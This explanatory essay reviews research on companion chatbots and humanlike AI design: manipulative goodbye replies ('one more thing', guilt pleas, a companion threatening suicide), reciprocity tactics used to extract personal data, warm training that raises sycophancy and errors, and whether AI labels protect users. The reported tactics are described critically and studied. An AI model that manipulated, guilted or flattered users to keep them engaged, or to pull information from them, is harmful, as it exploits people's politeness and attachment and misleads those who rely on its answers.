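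Companion apps, sold as friends, partners or confidants, pushed harder to keep users talking. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One man told his companion that its replies had cheered him up. The conversation might have ended there, but the chatbot asked whether he felt "a soft warmth, or just relief".

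Businesses can use customers' social habits to collect information. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) contains instructions for a customer service chatbot to answer the customer's message, add a linking sentence, and then ask for information the company wants. A customer who has just received help may find it rude to ignore the question.

These examples do not show how much longer a question makes people stay. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. But people probably express romantic interest mostly in conversations they already want to continue. Better evidence comes from an experiment on saying goodbye.

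### Taking leave politely

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells. They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with the wellbeing app Flourish and with a companion from an earlier experiment. More than half of the longest conversations contained a farewell.

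A goodbye signals that a user is about to leave an app. To test how companion apps respond, researchers had the language model GPT-4o play the user. It held 200 conversations on each of six apps, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They classified 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation.

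The definition of manipulation is broad. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. But even if none of those counted as manipulative, the average would still be about 25%.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4, and then choose a goodbye message to send. Jessie gave one of six replies, five of them copied from real apps. Participants could then press a button to leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

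| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Further messages | Polite, among those who wrote again | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | not measured | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 55% | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 54% | 70 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 39% | 60 |
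| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 44% | 74 |
| Promise of "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 22% | 43 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The headline figure, a 14-fold increase, is for messages sent after the promise of "one more thing". It is so large partly because people who got the neutral farewell sent almost no messages. The same promise added about 80 seconds to the conversation.

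When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test of the "one more thing" reply with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57, so enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The reply worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations, so it did not depend on people having had time to develop a relationship. The ruder replies seem to have worked partly by making people angry enough to write back.

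Politeness also played a part. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and found courteous or softened answers in 43% of them. One participant told the pleading chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, so some of the extra messages were repeated goodbyes.

The experiment probably overstates how well these replies keep people who want to leave. The researchers told participants to send a farewell, so they had not decided to leave themselves, and they were doing paid work. The neutral reply also closed the exchange, while the others gave participants something to respond to. An ordinary question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, might have kept people nearly as long without any emotional pressure. If so, much of the effect comes from the habit of answering when spoken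 to.

The promise of "one more thing" should worry users most, because it kept people in the conversation longest and did not make them want to quit. De Freitas said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are bad at detecting this tactic. His own results are more mixed, since people rated the promise as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Noticing the tactic can help, because curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate (HBS AI Institute, *The Prompt*, 2026).

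### Returning a confidence

Friends often become close by confiding in each other in turn, and Moon found in 2000 that people told a computer more about themselves when it had first told them something about itself. Companion apps can invent an unlimited number of confidences. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, had a companion that claimed to be autistic too, with a family that had never understood it. He said this helped his mental health and that the $40 he paid was worth it.

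Hiniker and colleagues also found chatbots that treated an ordinary remark as a brave confession, thanked the user for trusting them and promised not to judge. Such replies make it seem that the user has already confided in the chatbot, so the user may find it easier to reveal something that really is private.

People seem to disclose more about themselves after a chatbot does the same. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites experiments that found this, though the benefit depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), 40 of 43 people gave personal information to a chatbot that used a strategy of social reciprocity, while 12 of 50 gave any on a form.

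That comparison does not isolate the effect of reciprocity. A chatbot that appealed to benefits for the user did just as well, with 39 of 40 people disclosing. The researchers also added the form in a later experiment, and a chatbot, unlike a form, can ask again when someone skips a question. The large gap is therefore better evidence that conversation gets people to disclose than that people feel obliged to return a confidence.

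### Not hurting feelings

Some companion chatbots appeal directly to the user's sympathy. One of Hiniker and colleagues' interviewees had a companion that would suddenly beg not to be abandoned. The interviewee sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed the button for a different reply, but then felt bad for having "erased or ignored" what it had written. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a user who swore every morning that she loved her companion, which kept asking whether she meant it. When a third user wanted to end the relationship, the chatbot threatened suicide, which frightened her even though she knew it was not a person.

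The experiment's results for such appeals are less alarming. The plea that the chatbot existed only for the user kept people 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did, the smallest gain of the five, and it greatly increased their intention to quit. De Freitas and colleagues measured guilt and found that it did not explain why people stayed. They had expected this because guilt usually arises between people who are already close, and the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes.

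Interviews with long-term users fit that explanation. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of accounts by teenage users of companion apps, one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes users who felt obliged to protect their AI partner's memories even though they doubted the partner was real. These accounts show that such guilt exists, but not how common it is. Chen and Hiniker, for example, sought out people who had AI partners.

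### Can people owe a machine little and still be moved by it?

In most of the money games, people felt less obligation to a machine than to a person and reported less guilt about exploiting it. A chatbot's pleas can still work on the same sort of people, because curiosity, irritation and habitual politeness can all keep someone in a conversation without any sense of duty.

The sacrifice is also small for each user, since the plea kept people about half a minute longer, but the extra time adds up for a company. A user who said goodbye five times a day and stayed 26 seconds longer each time would spend about 13 extra hours a year on the app. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts through that much repetition, and people may well learn to ignore the pleas.

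People seem to respond socially to a machine even when they know it is one. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature died if neglected. Owners knew it was not alive and looked after it anyway. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that almost all chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, which is a reason to doubt that reminders alone will protect them.

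For a minority, the duty may not be small. The teenager who felt guilty about a classmate was weighing a real relationship against a chatbot's apparent feelings. The money games don't show how such people would treat their companions, because the players had only just met the machines. People give less to strangers than to friends, so someone who would cheat an unfamiliar program for $2 might be generous to a chatbot companion they have had for two years. Researchers could test this by having companion users play the same games with their own companions.

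### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

If guilt needs a relationship, it matters whether users form one with a product over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To create the versions, the researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, such as claiming feelings or showing an interest in the user, and strengthened or weakened it. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, and users could not persuade the model to change its manner.

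In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants were 6 points sadder on average when conversations with a warm version ended. This sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones, while participants felt less understood by the model. Most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the study's approaching end as much as a steadily deepening bond.

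At the end of the long study, 44% of participants chose to spend time saying goodbye to the model. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. This suggests that the farewell became more than automatic politeness, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long and short studies. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so warmth was not the only reason.

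Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they grew sadder about parting with the model while liking it less. Small random changes in the two ratings would put some people in that group, so the comparison between versions is more informative than this figure alone. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who used a warm version to discuss personal matters.

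The month did not measurably improve people's wellbeing or social lives. However, those with warm versions placed the machine 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI can be conscious.

People may come to feel close to a chatbot without much personalisation. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions remembered earlier conversations or had information about the user, and others did not. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

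Researchers disagree about whether to call these bonds attachment. In HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas argues that attachment theory is the right framework for them. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found meaningful connections but not enough evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues' results are compatible with the review, because sadness that a conversation has ended is much weaker than attachment in the clinical sense.

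### Who is most affected?

Small average effects can hide large effects on a few people. In the earlier four-week trial that compared text with two kinds of voice, people who trusted the chatbot and found it socially attractive became more dependent on it, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026).

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) expect the greatest risk among people who are isolated, socially anxious or insecure in their relationships, and among those with some mental illnesses. A socially anxious person may prefer a companion that never rejects anyone, and so get less practice with people. Someone with psychosis may form firm beliefs on little evidence, and a chatbot that agrees with everything can strengthen those beliefs. Two of the paper's contributors have seen similar patterns in their clinical work, but the argument rests mostly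 on what psychiatrists know about these conditions, and controlled studies of such patients are still lacking.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. However, nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, and some people may have turned to the app because their friendships were already failing.

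Age probably also matters. Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults before their trial and found that a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, with younger people more likely to do so. Teenagers have the least experience of what a reasonable partner asks for, but the farewell experiments tested only adults.

### Design or training?

Some of this behaviour is clearly deliberate. Someone wrote the instructions for the customer service chatbot that slips in a question, and app makers decide where their paywalls go. One user told Hiniker and colleagues that arguing with a companion quickly used up the free allowance, and then they had to pay.

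Other behaviour can arise without anyone asking for it. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies, then train it to produce more like the highly rated ones. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people like replies that agree with them, so a model trained this way learns to flatter. Kirk and colleagues add that raters usually judge single conversations, when a warm manner is most appealing, so the ratings don't reflect the later decline in its appeal. They tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

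Users can also be the source of threatening or possessive replies. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had based on someone with a mental illness in a book. On an app full of such characters, a possessive reply may come from the story rather than from a plan to keep people online.

De Freitas and colleagues do not know which of these explains the farewells in their audit. Flourish shows that an app can avoid such farewells. A company that measures which replies lengthen conversations and keeps those replies has also chosen them, even if none of its staff wrote them.

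A company can change or sell a companion's manner, whatever its origin. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve after an update alters a companion's personality. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and models in December 2026. The sale includes companions that users are attached to.

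### The case for warmth

Many people want a warm chatbot and say that it helps them. One user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) felt close to a chatbot after losing a real-life friend, and another liked that it would not judge or "ghost" them. A participant in *Digital Companionship* felt more confident in public and with other people because of an AI partner. For someone with no one to call at night, a companion that always answers may be much better than nothing. It seems patronising to tell adults that their comfort doesn't count because it came from a machine.

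Defenders can also argue that warmth makes a system easier to use. Everyone knows how to hold a conversation, and someone who feels at ease may explain a problem more fully. Participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues rated moderately warm models the most engaging but did not find warm models more helpful than cold ones.

The evidence on whether AI companions reduce loneliness is mixed. De Freitas and his colleagues found that they made people feel less lonely, in research that included a week of daily conversations, but Kirk and colleagues found no lasting gain after a month. Both results may be right, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing a person's social life, and a sample of the general public includes many people who were not lonely. About a third of the users in *Digital Companionship* reported negative consequences, including shame about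 the relationship.

The case for making companions warm depends little on making them hard to leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that a companion could respond supportively when a user is busy, leave first to explore other activities, or reassure users that it feels no distress when they are offline. Even the neutral reply in the farewell experiment was kind. Jessie wished people "a calm and peaceful day", and most of them left.

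## Does humanlike design lead people to trust a machine too much?

The warm manner that keeps people talking to a companion app could also make them believe what it tells them. But a chatbot's friendliness is no guide to whether its answer about a rash or a tax rule is correct. Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Humanlike design would upset that match if it made people rely on a machine more without making the machine more reliable.

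Researchers can measure stated trust by asking people how much they trust a system, or measure reliance by observing whether people act on what it tells them. The two can differ. For example, someone may say in a survey that chatbots are unreliable and still paste a chatbot's answer into an email to avoid ten minutes of checking. Reliance matters more for calibration, since people make mistakes by acting on wrong answers.

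### Counting misplaced trust

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Maya accepts 72 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and chooses the opposite answer whenever she rejects one. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and her rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Rejecting a right answer is underreliance, and her rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. She gets 82 questions right, including the 72 right answers she accepted and the 10 wrong ones she rejected.

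Now suppose that giving the assistant a humanlike voice leads Maya to accept half of the answers she would otherwise have rejected, whether right or wrong.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Maya's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 72 | 10 | 82 | 82 |
| With the voice | 76 | 15 | 91 | 81 |

With the voice, Maya accepted nine more answers but scored one point lower. Her underreliance fell from 10% to 5%, but her overreliance rose to 75%. The voice did not help her tell right answers from wrong ones. If she had been rejecting mostly right answers before, the same change would have improved her score, so accepting more answers is not harmful in itself.

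Comparing totals can also mislead. With text only, Maya accepted 82 answers from an assistant that was right 80 times, which looks like good calibration even though she accepted half of its mistakes. If she had accepted 80 answers at random, the totals would have matched exactly, but she would have scored only about 68. Experimenters therefore decide in advance which answers will be wrong and count acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

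This method works less well when people use a language model to write an essay or weigh a decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, a 2025 paper, asks whether someone who accepts a model's argument but ignores its recommendation has relied on it. It suggests defining overreliance as relying on the model and not getting the desired result. But by that definition, someone who follows a model's sound investment advice and loses money has relied on it too much.

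### A voice, a name and the word "I"

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language model 20 set questions on subjects such as medication, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Separately, the answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", but were otherwise worded identically.

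People who heard the voice rated the system as slightly more humanlike, by less than one point out of 25, and rated its answers as more accurate, even though the answers were the same. The voice did not change how trustworthy they found the system overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. The word "I" had no consistent effect, making answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate.

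People who found the system more humanlike also found it more trustworthy, but the voice made it seem more humanlike without raising its overall trustworthiness. A survey would have shown only the correlation, which would have looked like evidence that humanlike design creates trust. The correlation may exist because some people give high ratings on every scale.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the same cues on 1,530 Americans from four generations. Those aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less humanlike and its answers as less accurate than older people did. The researchers found no sign that the voice affected one generation more than another, a difference one might expect if only people who grew up without talking machines responded to them.

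Both experiments collected only ratings, so neither shows whether participants would have acted on a wrong answer. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) also measured behaviour in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about everyday matters such as food. Some used a plain version with a robot emoji, while others used a version with a human emoji and a name such as Alex, which wrote informally and varied its response speed. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot was warm, empathetic and curious about the user.

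When the chatbot had both sets of humanlike features, people rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale and wrote more to it, but they did not find it more competent or intelligent. In a trust game with real stakes, they sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations.

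These averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians said they trusted the humanlike chatbot more, while Japanese participants trusted it less when it had the humanlike name and style without the sociable conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may be familiar enough with humanlike machines to notice when one seems inauthentic. But each version had only about 100 users per country, and the study compared many outcomes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

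The trust game also measures only one kind of trust. Whether people send points to a chatbot depends on whether they expect some back, much as cooperation depends on what players expect of a partner. The game doesn't show whether people would believe the chatbot about the dose of a medicine. A null result after four minutes of small talk is good evidence that a name and an emoji don't make people trust a machine in general, but much weaker evidence that they don't make people trust its advice.

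### A friendly manner and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer to explore the topic further at the end. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

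People with the warm chatbot had roughly twice the odds of agreeing with its wrong answers as people with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to overreliance. But warmth raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the two estimates are so close, warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree whether the chatbot was right or wrong, as the voice did in Maya's case. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two groups. Since each question had four options, some of those who rejected a wrong answer probably chose another wrong one.

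Being able to check the chatbot's answers didn't solve the problem. Eighty-two people looked at ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. The chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to whether people checked, but their existing trust in chatbots did. People who trusted chatbots did better when this one was right and worse when it was wrong. People who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

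A warm manner can also make a chatbot's answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five language models on the rewritten conversations. They tested the original and warm models on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

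The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, and warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models say the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

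Further tests suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, they did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models did nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

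Ibrahim and colleagues think the models may have learned a human habit. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm language in human writing tends to appear alongside reluctance to contradict. All five models date from 2024, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones. Warmth need not make a model less accurate, since a good therapist can disagree kindly, and the researchers suggest training models on examples of kind disagreement.

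An assistant's extra errors can do more harm when users also accept its answers more often. Suppose warm training reduces the number of right answers from Maya's assistant from 80 to 73 out of 100. If she accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as with text only, her score would fall from 82 to about 79. At the higher acceptance rates found with the voice, it would fall to about 76. Neither study measured this combined effect, because Yazan and colleagues fixed the number of wrong answers and Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without users.

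### Turning down good advice

People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, even when it was right. Their doubts helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them more when it was right, so they were slightly less accurate overall, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same doubts would mostly make people reject correct answers.

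Earlier findings seemed to conflict. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, an influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" found that people forgave errors by AI less readily than errors by humans, while a 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation" found that people preferred advice from AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when each occurs.

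Researchers found that people preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, only when it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. Otherwise people preferred the human, by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to favour AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. Someone might accept that a program reads scans better than a doctor and still want the doctor to decide on treatment, because their own case feels unusual.

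These preferences may be justified, since it makes sense to prefer a human where humans do the job better. The analysis compared preferences, not the quality of the resulting decisions. Coders, not participants, judged how capable AI seemed at each task. Anwar and Georgalos point out that the preference for AI was weaker in studies that measured behaviour instead of attitudes. People may therefore praise a machine's advice more readily than they follow it.

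Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed two decades of experiments with 76,142 consumers. They found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations, which varied with the setting and was changing quickly. They think part of this aversion results from how researchers study the question.

Making a machine more humanlike might reduce people's aversion to it. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) lists anthropomorphism, along with capability and role, among the features that affect whether people accept AI. But a cue that makes people accept more good advice will usually make them accept more bad advice too, unless it also helps them tell the two apart.

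### Why people can like a machine without believing it

People judge one another on both warmth and competence, and may like a friend without trusting their tax advice. The same seems to hold for chatbots. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions and found that a model's warmth predicted both how much people trusted it and how humanlike they found it, while its competence predicted trust but not how humanlike it seemed.

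That would explain why, in six countries, a name and a friendlier style did not change how competent people thought the chatbot was. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports a similar split among people who watched videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to credit the models with more mental abilities. But when 604 people watched one of the videos, or none, and then used a fictitious model to answer factual questions, they agreed with its answers about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen.

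The split is incomplete because warmth also predicted trust, and the voice in the first experiment by Cohn and colleagues made individual answers seem more accurate. A cue may affect how someone judges a single answer, when they have little else to go on, without changing their general opinion of the machine. According to *Disclosure By Design*, a voice also adds intonation and emotion, which listeners automatically process as signs of who is speaking and why.

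Most of these experiments also compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show the effect of conversation itself. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people found information more credible in a conversational format than in static text, and found errors harder to spot. In another study they cite, people trusted ChatGPT more than Google even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. If fluent conversation already persuades people, giving the chatbot a name and an emoji may add little.

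Humanlike design can also reduce trust. It raises expectations, so a failure makes people angrier and less satisfied, according to *Humanizing Machines* (2025). People who get a wrong answer from a machine that seemed to understand them may then reject its later correct answers.

### Do remedies reduce errors?

A warning helps only if people can use it to tell good answers from bad. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and expresses doubt about 20, of which 15 are wrong. A user who looks up the correct answers to those 20 and accepts the rest ends up with 95 correct answers. If the assistant instead put the same disclaimer under every answer, and the user also looked up 20 but picked them at random, the user would end up with about 84.

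*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments on ways to warn users, including uncertain wording, general warnings, disclaimers and highlighting. Uncertain wording can make people rely on a model less, but it doesn't necessarily reduce their errors. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested it with people who were answering medical questions and were free to look elsewhere. According to Yazan and colleagues, searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with access to the AI still got fewer questions right than people without it.

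The wording of a hedge can also fail to convey doubt. According to *Humanizing Machines*, Americans tend to hear "maybe" as politeness, while Koreans tend to hear it as evasion. An American might therefore mistake a real warning about a drug dose for politeness. "I found two sources that disagree" would be harder to misread, provided it was true.

Explanations can increase misplaced trust in a machine instead of correcting it, because fluent reasons make a wrong answer more convincing. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when those explanations were wrong.

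Less humanlike wording has little measured benefit. Replacing "I" with "the system" had no general effect on ratings of accuracy, and the two experiments that tried this did not measure errors. Removing warmth made people agree less with a chatbot's wrong answers, and probably made them agree less with its right ones too. The best argument for a plainer style is that it may keep the model accurate, since models trained to be cold made fewer errors than the warm ones.

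Telling people that a language model is a machine had a more specific effect. People who watched a video describing it as a machine agreed with 57% of answers that contradicted themselves, compared with 62% across all the groups, but did not become more suspicious of consistent answers. This is closer to better judgement than to general distrust. The experimenters made half of the contradictory answers correct, however, so suspicion of them could do little to improve accuracy. Contradictions may be a more useful sign of error outside the laboratory.

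Knowledge of chatbots may help people tell good answers from bad. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI did better when the chatbot was wrong, and not reliably worse when it was right. Trust, by contrast, helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. But the researchers measured familiarity only after the task and did not assign it at random, so the better performers may simply have been more careful. A trial could test whether such knowledge can be taught by teaching some users how chatbots fail, then counting both the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject.

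## Does telling people that they face an AI protect them?

Lawmakers hope that telling people they are talking to a machine will protect them in several ways, although disclosure, unlike a warning about errors, doesn't tell users how far to rely on the machine. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) describes the EU's new disclosure duties as reducing "the risk of deception and manipulation". Lawmakers who require companion apps to remind users that they are talking to software also hope to stop people from becoming dependent.

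Disclosure keeps people from being deceived into thinking that a program is a person. It may also change what they buy, believe or feel, but that depends a great deal on the situation.

### A sales call that discloses first

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Choi and colleagues describe the offer as an attractive loan renewal. Some of the customers called by a chatbot learned at the start that it was one, some learned later, and some never did.

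The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%, which would put it roughly level with the inexperienced workers. Hang-ups did not account for the drop. Customers who knew it was a chatbot were curt, ended the call sooner and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same program.

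This effect is far larger than the ten-point drop in cooperation when players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma knew their partner was a program. One reason may be that a customer loses nothing by turning down a sales offer. People often hear a human caller out because cutting someone off feels rude, and a customer who doesn't feel that way about a machine may never hear the terms.

It's less clear that disclosure protected anyone. It may have led some customers to turn down a good renewal because they underrated a competent caller, and it may have saved others from a loan they would have regretted. The experiment measured only purchases, so a follow-up on repayments or regrets would have been needed to tell which was more common.

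The drop was smaller when customers were told later, presumably because they had already formed an opinion of the caller. It was also smaller among customers with experience of AI, so it may be smaller now that so many people use chatbots. But familiarity may not remove the effect, since the machine penalty in the games with ChatGPT was no smaller among people who had used it before.

### Persuasive messages

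Labels have had much less effect on the persuasiveness of written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author named.

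The messages raised support by almost 10 points out of 100 on average. Support differed by only 0.1 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than two points. Nearly all readers who saw the AI label believed it.

In a study of 4,976 British and American participants, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when the headlines had an AI label. The label had this effect on both true and false headlines, so it did not help readers tell which were true. The Debrief describes an experiment with a worse result, in which disclosure made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

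These findings are compatible with the persuasion result if readers can think less of a source and still be persuaded by its argument. Gallegos and colleagues' readers, though, did not rate the labelled message as less accurate, perhaps because the label described the model as an expert.

A label might have more chance to work in a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its goal.

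The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points when people could read its instructions. In every group, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. The instructions did, and people who read them argued back more, found the chatbot colder and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

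The researchers required everyone to exchange at least two messages, but in a real campaign many people might have closed the window after reading the instructions. The chatbot was also meant to persuade with facts, so the halving of its effect may mean that people resisted good arguments as well as bad ones.

Revealing a commercial purpose had less effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep. The researchers secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored" and promoted those books in different ways.

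| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot showed them first, neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 41% | 10% |

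The score is the share of the products a person named as promoted that were in fact promoted, and anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about six percentage points. That difference could be due to chance, though the margins of error also allow for a drop of around 12 points. Learning that a book is sponsored gives a reader no particular reason to think it dull, but learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its goal is a good reason to discount what it says.

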